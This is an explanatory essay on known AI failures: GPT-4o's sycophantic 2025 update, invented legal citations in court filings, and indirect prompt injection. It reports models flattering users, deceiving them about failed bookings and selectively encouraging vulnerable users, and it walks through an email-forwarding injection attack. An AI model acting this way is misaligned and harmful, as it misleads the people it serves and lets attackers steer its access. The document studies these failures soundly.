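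The new version flattered people. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company regarded this as a safety concern because it could affect mental health. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users were due to follow on 29 April, according to an announcement by Altman reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

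By then the model's personality was a big news story. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. He found OpenAI's first explanation rather thin, and thought it more notable that the company had published one at all.

### How a reward for approval can tip the balance

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

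One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal.

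An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are:

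- honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins when 0.6*w* is greater than 0.2, which means when approval has more than one third of the weight.

| Approval's share of the weight | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

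The flattering reply can also come to score higher while approval's share of the weight stays the same. Suppose approval has 30% of the weight and the primary signal 70%, and the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. The developers then add a third signal, perhaps for up-to-date facts, which scores both replies equally, and give it 20 points of the primary signal's weight. The flattering reply now leads by 0.02. Neither the approval signal nor the third signal would have caused this without the other, so a team that tested each one separately would have found nothing wrong.

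Training then magnifies small differences in score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. In this idealised form, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If there are only two possible replies, one of them flattering, the odds of flattery grow or shrink by a factor of e^(β × *gap*), where *gap* is the flattering reply's reward minus the other's.

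Suppose a model flatters 10% of the time and β is 50. If approval has 20% of the weight, the flattering reply trails by 0.08 and training cuts flattery to about 0.2%. If approval has 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training raises flattery to about 45%. Whether training reduces or increases flattery therefore depends on which side of the threshold the weights fall. Shapira and colleagues also show that this kind of training can only amplify replies the model already gives, so the effect disappears if the starting model never flatters. In their experiments, learned rewards commonly favoured agreement, and this gap in reward changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

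This theory came after the incident, so it helps to explain the failure but did not predict it. No published experiment supports OpenAI's diagnosis either. To find out how much the thumbs signal contributed, the company would have had to retrain the model without it and compare the results.

### Why the checks let the update through

OpenAI's test sets generally gave good results, including those for behaviour, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some of its researchers were also studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not made that research part of its release process.

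The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they were little help here. A model can refuse to help build a weapon and still tell someone that a terrible plan is brilliant. OpenAI did not mention any red teaming of this update in its account.

The experienced staff who tested the model by talking with it came closest to catching the problem. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but these testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

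The last check was an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had to weigh the unease of a few testers against good scores and satisfied users. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B result was much weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI compared the two versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the new version on thumbs ratings. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. Adding more users would only have made the same misleading measurement more precise. Nor does the difficulty of catching rare failures excuse the miss, because the change in behaviour did show up in the test results, as an improvement.

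A rating given within seconds can't reflect consequences that appear a month later. Someone who is told that quitting a job is brave may press thumbs-up and later regret quitting. OpenAI's first statement, as Willison quotes it, conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What researchers had already shown

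In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra described the general cause in her essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Some are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and others are Schemers, who have their own plans. The child can judge applicants only by their behavior in tests a child can devise, and any of the three types could do well.

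Cotra argued that developers who train models on human ratings have the same difficulty, because people will sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good. One example was a financial adviser model that puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. The essay was about powerful future systems, and its examples were fraud, fabricated news and covertly released pathogens. A product team could have learned from it to distrust approval as a target, but it didn't include a test for a chatbot that praises everything.

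Perez and colleagues demonstrated the behaviour the following year. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. A simulated user gives a biography that reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view. Perez and colleagues also suspected that human preferences were the cause. But the questions were artificial, and it was unclear whether finished products behaved the same way.

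In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported tests of sycophancy in five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. When asked to comment on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, the assistants praised the same text more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed not to. When the researchers questioned the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also tended to go along with users who credited famous poems to the wrong poet, even though they could name the right one when asked.

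The team then looked for the cause in the data. It had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies, in which a person had marked the better one, for 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and people also favored truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

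Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A preference model is trained to predict which reply people would prefer, and its scores are used to train the chatbot. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

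Their evidence is mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers used the preference model only to pick the best of several replies. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. The paper supports the claim that human ratings are part of the cause, but not that they are the only cause.

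The closest prediction of the cause OpenAI suspected appeared in November 2024, less than six months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed that companies would be tempted to train on thumbs ratings, because the ratings are free to collect and satisfied users are good for business. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this way, using other language models to play the users and give the ratings.

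The model became harmful within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted support for drug use or violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their tickets were booked, because users rated bad news poorly and could not see the error. In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from what it knew about them, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an A/B test, because 98% of users would get good advice and the average rating would look excellent.

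Perez and colleagues had shown the behaviour, and Sharma and colleagues had shown it in released products. Cotra had outlined the cause, and Williams and colleagues had reproduced a version of the behaviour using the kind of feedback that OpenAI later added. An important difference is that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main reward in their experiment but only one of several signals in OpenAI's training. None of these works predicted that a set of changes, each harmless on its own, would weaken a reward that had been limiting flattery.

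### Would the existing tests have caught it?

Sharma and colleagues published their code and test questions, so OpenAI could easily have run them on the new GPT-4o. The tests might still have missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran sycophancy tests from the 2023 paper on their own manipulative models and often found no increase in sycophancy scores. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but left much of the harm in place.

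The GPT-4o problem was probably easier to detect. Williams and colleagues' models misbehaved in particular situations, and in one experiment only with a small minority of users, while the April update changed how ChatGPT treated people in general. Asking the old and new versions to comment on the same hundred bad ideas would have had a good chance of showing a difference. Williams and colleagues also found that another language model could spot overt encouragement of harm when it read conversations like the ones used in training. Only the developer can run that check, because no one else has those conversations.

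### Do people really prefer flattery?

The answer matters for every developer that uses ratings or A/B tests, and three later studies suggest that OpenAI's test users were not unusual.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was objective.

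Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also found that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In two experiments in their 2025 preprint, sycophantic models were rated about 9% higher in quality. That difference is modest, but a developer comparing two candidate models would normally be very pleased with it.

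The evidence most similar to OpenAI's thumbs signal comes from real users of Anthropic's Claude.ai, a competitor. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed their feedback and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The authors caution that this could partly reflect a real human wish to defer to someone else.

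Researchers at Meta counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user deserved correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to three large sets of human preferences. In the set that Sharma and colleagues used in 2023, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In a set designed to capture diverse values, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement arose where the user was right.

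But for mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users vote between two models' answers, and −2.3 points in the diverse set. People who vote on replies to their own questions seem more easily flattered than annotators whom researchers recruit to think about values. If so, users' thumbs ratings are a worse source of reward than careful paid ratings, at least for personal matters.

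In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) took a chatbot that was already about as sycophantic as the market average and instructed it to be more so. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like some agreement but dislike too much. This could help explain why the April update pleased a small test group and then annoyed the public, though OpenAI published too little about its test to confirm it. Tastes also differ, and some users later became so attached to GPT-4o that they protested when OpenAI withdrew it.

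### What sycophancy does to people

When OpenAI rolled back the update, researchers knew much more about sycophantic models than about their effects on people. Cheng and colleagues published some of the first controlled evidence of these effects. They first tested 11 models with 11,587 prompts. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The comparable human rate is zero only because the researchers chose the posts this way.

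They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, the people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among people who only imagined being in a quarrel. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a significant difference to these results.

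Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make economic and social decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and say beforehand which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But talking to it moved people away from their first leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite effect. The extra-sycophantic version cancelled most of the benefit, but it did not push people further towards their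 first leaning than those who had no chatbot.

The two results are compatible because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a better adviser. Even a flatterer may mention something the user had not considered. The topic of the advice also matters, since few people feel as defensive about a portfolio as about a quarrel with a friend. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, because users will get advice from one version or the other.

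### OpenAI's response and the rates since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Other changes included an early testing phase for volunteers and release notes that list known limitations. The company later began replaying past conversations through unreleased models.

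Scores have improved on the tests that developers now use. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, on the benchmark website Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering. Lower scores are better, and the two GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% below GPT-4o's. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to an online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). Both comparisons involve models from 2025, and the two companies used different tests, so these numbers can't be used to rank one company against the other.

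Conlon and Schwardmann provide a partial outside check. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. This result is less encouraging than the companies' figures, but it rules out a steady deterioration.

Tests that leave out memory may also make a company's product look considerably less sycophantic than it is. OpenAI suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

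### What the release added

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode". The paper was written after the rollback and cites it as evidence, but the earlier record also supports the claim. Researchers had described the cause in 2021, demonstrated the behaviour in 2022, measured it in commercial assistants in 2023 and produced it in a model by training on simulated thumbs ratings in 2024. OpenAI's own staff had discussed the risk. The critics are right that the problem was known, and this was one of the failures that developers had seen in deployed systems but not made a priority.

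Most of that research could have been done without any public release. Sharma and colleagues tested products because they wanted to study products, but their questions would work just as well on an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users in their experiment.

Public use even helped cause the failure. OpenAI could add a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only because ChatGPT had millions of users, and it had earlier cited user feedback as a way to make ChatGPT more accurate. The A/B test, itself a small release, then supported the wrong decision. Defenders of iterative deployment usually count such data as a benefit of release, but here OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from both the ratings and the test before the full release exposed the mistake.

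Still, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons from the release was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. No laboratory experiment could have established this, but OpenAI could have learned it from records of the version people were already using, without giving them a more sycophantic one.

The public reaction also helped OpenAI decide how much sycophancy was too much. Every assistant that Sharma and colleagues tested was sycophantic to some degree, so OpenAI could not have determined an acceptable level from a test score, and a team under pressure to ship could have explained away a moderate increase. After two days of full release, the company no longer thought the behaviour acceptable. This is the best argument for release in the GPT-4o case, though release did more to prompt OpenAI to act than to reveal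 the fault. A rule that let uneasy testers delay a launch might have had the same effect, but OpenAI adopted one only after the rollback.

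## Invented legal citations: a known flaw that became costly in court

Invented legal citations are easier to identify than excessive flattery in GPT-4o. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but nobody could say exactly how much flattery was too much. Invented citations are also the clearest of the six examples of a flaw that researchers knew about well before it cost anyone money.

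### Why a model invents a case

An American case citation has a rigid form. "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts. A model trained on thousands of citations learns this form very well. But the numbers are arbitrary, so it cannot work out the volume and page of one case from those of another. If it has not memorised a case's numbers, the text it is most likely to produce is still something that looks like a citation.

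Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Their imaginary test is half true statements and half random, plausible errors. Any language model can take it, by counting a statement as true when it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The two tasks are then related by

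error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The authors argue that δ is small after pre-training. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so *V*/*E* is tiny. A model that misjudges 10% of such statements will therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time.

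"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple rule for arbitrary facts: a base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Something similar is probably true of citations, because a minor ruling about an airline may appear in only one document, while a famous Supreme Court decision appears in thousands.

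Invention is still avoidable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never invents anything. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

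The authors also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but none got the title or the year right. This is very similar to what happens when a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent.

### What people knew by early 2023

Researchers working on automatic summaries had encountered the problem years earlier. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check machine-written summaries against the original news articles. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained material that the article didn't support. The following year, the DeepMind team's list of risks included false legal advice and invented sources.

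The public saw invented citations in November 2022, when Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing articles, but scientists quickly showed that it made up papers and credited them to real researchers. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days.

Meta's website had warned that Galactica could hallucinate, and its staff could have found the fake papers in an afternoon by looking up the references. Defenders of iterative deployment could still count the release as a success, because it exposed the fault and Meta responded within days.

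About two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a notice that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. In March 2023 the company published a system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks. It warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because people stop checking a model they find reliable. This describes well what then went wrong in the courts, but the lawyers in the first famous case had filed their papers about two weeks before the card was published.

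### *Mata v. Avianca*

Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes the case in detail. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit.

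Steven Schwartz, who did the research, turned to ChatGPT because his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it answered without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", ChatGPT invented them. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

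Avianca's lawyers found the problem during routine work. On 15 March they told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and named seven of them. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

The one of these discussed at greatest length, "Varghese", begins as a claim over one man's wrongful death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Its citation belonged to a different, real case, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided "Varghese" confirmed that it was not genuine. Another invented case, "Petersen", cited itself as a precedent.

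Schwartz had looked for "Varghese" and failed to find it. He later asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that it did "indeed exist". He testified that he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up".

Castel found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's brief. The penalty was therefore largely for what they did after they had reason to know the opinions were fake.

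### The cases that followed

In 2023, the software blogger Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the case would deter other lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive and linked to a new database of such cases, which then held 116.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a database of AI hallucination cases in April 2025 because there was little data on whether hallucinations were a real problem in law. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

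The total is still rising, but new cases seem to be appearing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown largely to better models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The last figure covers 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200 cases, little more than half the previous total. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, so he has probably not yet found some recent decisions. Missing cases are less likely to explain the earlier fall from 462 to 376, but that fall could also have causes other than better models. Lawyers may check more, or judges may have tired of writing about invented citations.

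Many of the people caught are not lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases by June 2026, about 60% of them involving people who represented themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that in February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used Charlotin's database to count 239 American cases involving lawyers.

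National counts elsewhere are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. In Canada, National Magazine (2026) found 138 decisions that flagged fictitious citations: seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 up to 13 April. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 74% of them, so some of the others may be human error or fraud.

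### What the measurements found

The first large measurement of this flaw in law came after *Mata*. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models specific questions about real American federal cases and checked the answers against court records. GPT-4 hallucinated least, in 58% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 2 most, in 88%. The models did worse on lower court cases than on Supreme Court cases, which is consistent with models inventing more where training data is scarcer.

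Legal publishers responded with tools that search a database of real cases and give the results to the model before it answers. Magesh and colleagues later tested several of these tools and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, figures that UNC Law Library still cited in 2026. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support it, so the rates do not measure how often the tools invented cases.

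Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are dated, but they still show how early the flaw could have been measured. The tests required a model and a set of court records but no customers, so a developer could have run them before releasing ChatGPT.

The difference between invented and misused cases also affects how to interpret the recent decline. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities and seven real ones that the lawyers misrepresented. A search by name exposes a fabricated case in seconds, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented. Better search tools should therefore reduce fabrication faster than misrepresentation, and courts will probably miss more of the misrepresented cases.

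### Who skips the check

What a laboratory could not easily have measured is how people would use the answers. An invented case does no harm in court if the lawyer looks it up and deletes it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people draft a million court filings a year with AI, that 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and that nobody removes it from 10% of those faulty drafts. The number that reach a court is

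1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5,000

All the inputs in the table are invented too.

| Filings drafted with AI | Drafts with an invented case | Faulty drafts left unchecked | Faulty filings that reach a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 10% | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 15,000 |

In the third row, the model is five times more reliable, but the courts are no better off because people have stopped checking. The GPT-4 system card described this danger. A laboratory can measure the second column, but the first and third depend on how many people adopt the tool and how much they come to trust it.

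A developer could try to estimate the third column by giving a few hundred lawyers a research task and watching what they do. This would have been well worth trying before ChatGPT's release, and it might have revealed that some lawyers took the chatbot for a search engine. But lawyers who know that someone is watching will probably check more than tired lawyers with a deadline. It is also hard to imagine an experiment that reproduces Schwartz's behaviour, since he did check, found nothing and filed the citation anyway.

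Charlotin's database doesn't contain the missing share either, because it covers only decisions in which someone noticed the fault and a judge wrote about it, with no record of how many people used AI and checked its work. Stanford CIS, an academic centre for internet law, analysed the cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and attributed 56% to the plaintiff's side and 31% to the defence. Half of the cases in which the tool was identified involved ChatGPT. These figures could reflect who uses AI most and which tools they use, so they don't show that plaintiffs' lawyers are more careless or that ChatGPT is less reliable.

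Scientific papers offer better evidence on whether people check citations, because researchers can audit published references without waiting for anyone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate is 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone, a figure no developer could have produced before release. Each of those references got past an author who either did not look it up or did not care, and journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

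### Who pays

Castel wrote that when lawyers submit fake opinions, the other side spends time and money exposing them, the court neglects other work, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Avianca's lawyers did not ask for their costs, so the $5,000 penalty went to the court and nobody repaid the airline.

Later courts have sometimes ordered lawyers who filed false citations to cover other people's costs. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that this was the highest such figure in Canada (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150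 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

A client's freedom can also be at stake. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Penalties remain uneven. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a dissenting judge on the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, said a brief contained an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the consequences, and that candour or concealment often decides how severe they become, a pattern that *Mata* fits.

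Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes some courts that ban the use of AI and others that make people certify that they have checked their filings. The Fifth Circuit proposed such a certificate, then dropped the idea. UNC Law Library notes that one southern state changed its rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. US federal rules already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, and Judge Castel needed no new rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata*.

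All these measures apply to the people who file the documents. National Magazine complains that every institutional response in Canada has targeted users, and none the companies whose products invent the cases. This weakens the argument that release puts pressure on developers. Public anger over the GPT-4o update was directed at OpenAI, which rolled the update back within days, but courts fined lawyers for invented citations. OpenAI was already working on factual accuracy before *Mata*, so its later improvements are poor evidence that the courts made it act. In September 2025, more than two years after Castel's order, Kalai and colleagues found that most of the field's leading tests still rewarded models for guessing.

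## Indirect prompt injection: did its discovery need a released product?

The lawyers in *Mata* got into trouble because they believed what ChatGPT told them. Indirect prompt injection can harm even people who believe nothing the model tells them, because the model is following someone else's instructions. Neither of the 2021 risk lists included this attack, so of the six problems, it seems the most likely to have needed a released product for its discovery.

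### How a web page can give orders

A language model receives its input as one stream of text. When someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the surrounding software joins the developer's standing instructions, the person's request and the words of the page, and passes the result to the model. The model has been trained to follow instructions, but nothing in its design forces it to take them only from the developer and the user, so it can end up following a sentence on the page that reads like an instruction.

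Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* uses the example of a person who asks Claude to draft replies to emails. The attack could run like this:

1. The software fetches the new messages and adds them to the text that the model reads.
2. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward the person's other emails to the attacker.
3. The model treats the instruction as part of its job and writes a command for its email tool.
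4. The software runs the command with the person's own login.

The attacker only has to put words where the model will read them, which anyone can do by sending an email, without breaking into the account. On a web page, the page's author can hide the words from human readers by setting the font size to zero.

In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model supplies the malicious instruction. That person can make a company's chatbot say something embarrassing or reveal its confidential instructions, but usually can't access anyone else's data. Indirect injection is more dangerous because the attacker and the user are different people, and the model has the user's permissions.

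Developers can label each part of the text with its source. OpenAI published a format for this in March 2023 and wrote that it offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. But the model has to learn from training to take the labels into account, and it can still follow a persuasive passage despite its label.

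### Two older security problems

Security engineers had known about a similar flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. Many programs build commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting what a visitor types into a template. If the visitor types a name followed by some punctuation and a command to delete a table, the database may run that command.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) pointed out that programmers were building software on GPT-3 in the same way, by pasting a user's words onto a prewritten prompt. SQL has a dependable remedy for injection, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database never reads the data as a command. Willison wanted something similar for language models. One GPT-3 model already took its instruction and input in separate fields but was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison thought the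 remedy would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current language models.

The fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection because SQL has a formal grammar that marks exactly where a command ends, and ordinary language doesn't. Willison's *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) quotes a comment by a programmer who uses the name Glyph, who says that SQL injection is a syntax mistake that a programmer can correct, whereas a model that follows a sentence in its input is working as intended.

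The "confused deputy" problem is an even closer match for the indirect attack. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, that had permission to write to the directory where a computer company kept its billing records. A customer without that permission had the compiler save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler was using the company's authority on a file name supplied by the customer, and it could not track whose authority it was using. An email assistant has the same difficulty when it uses its owner's login while following text written by strangers.

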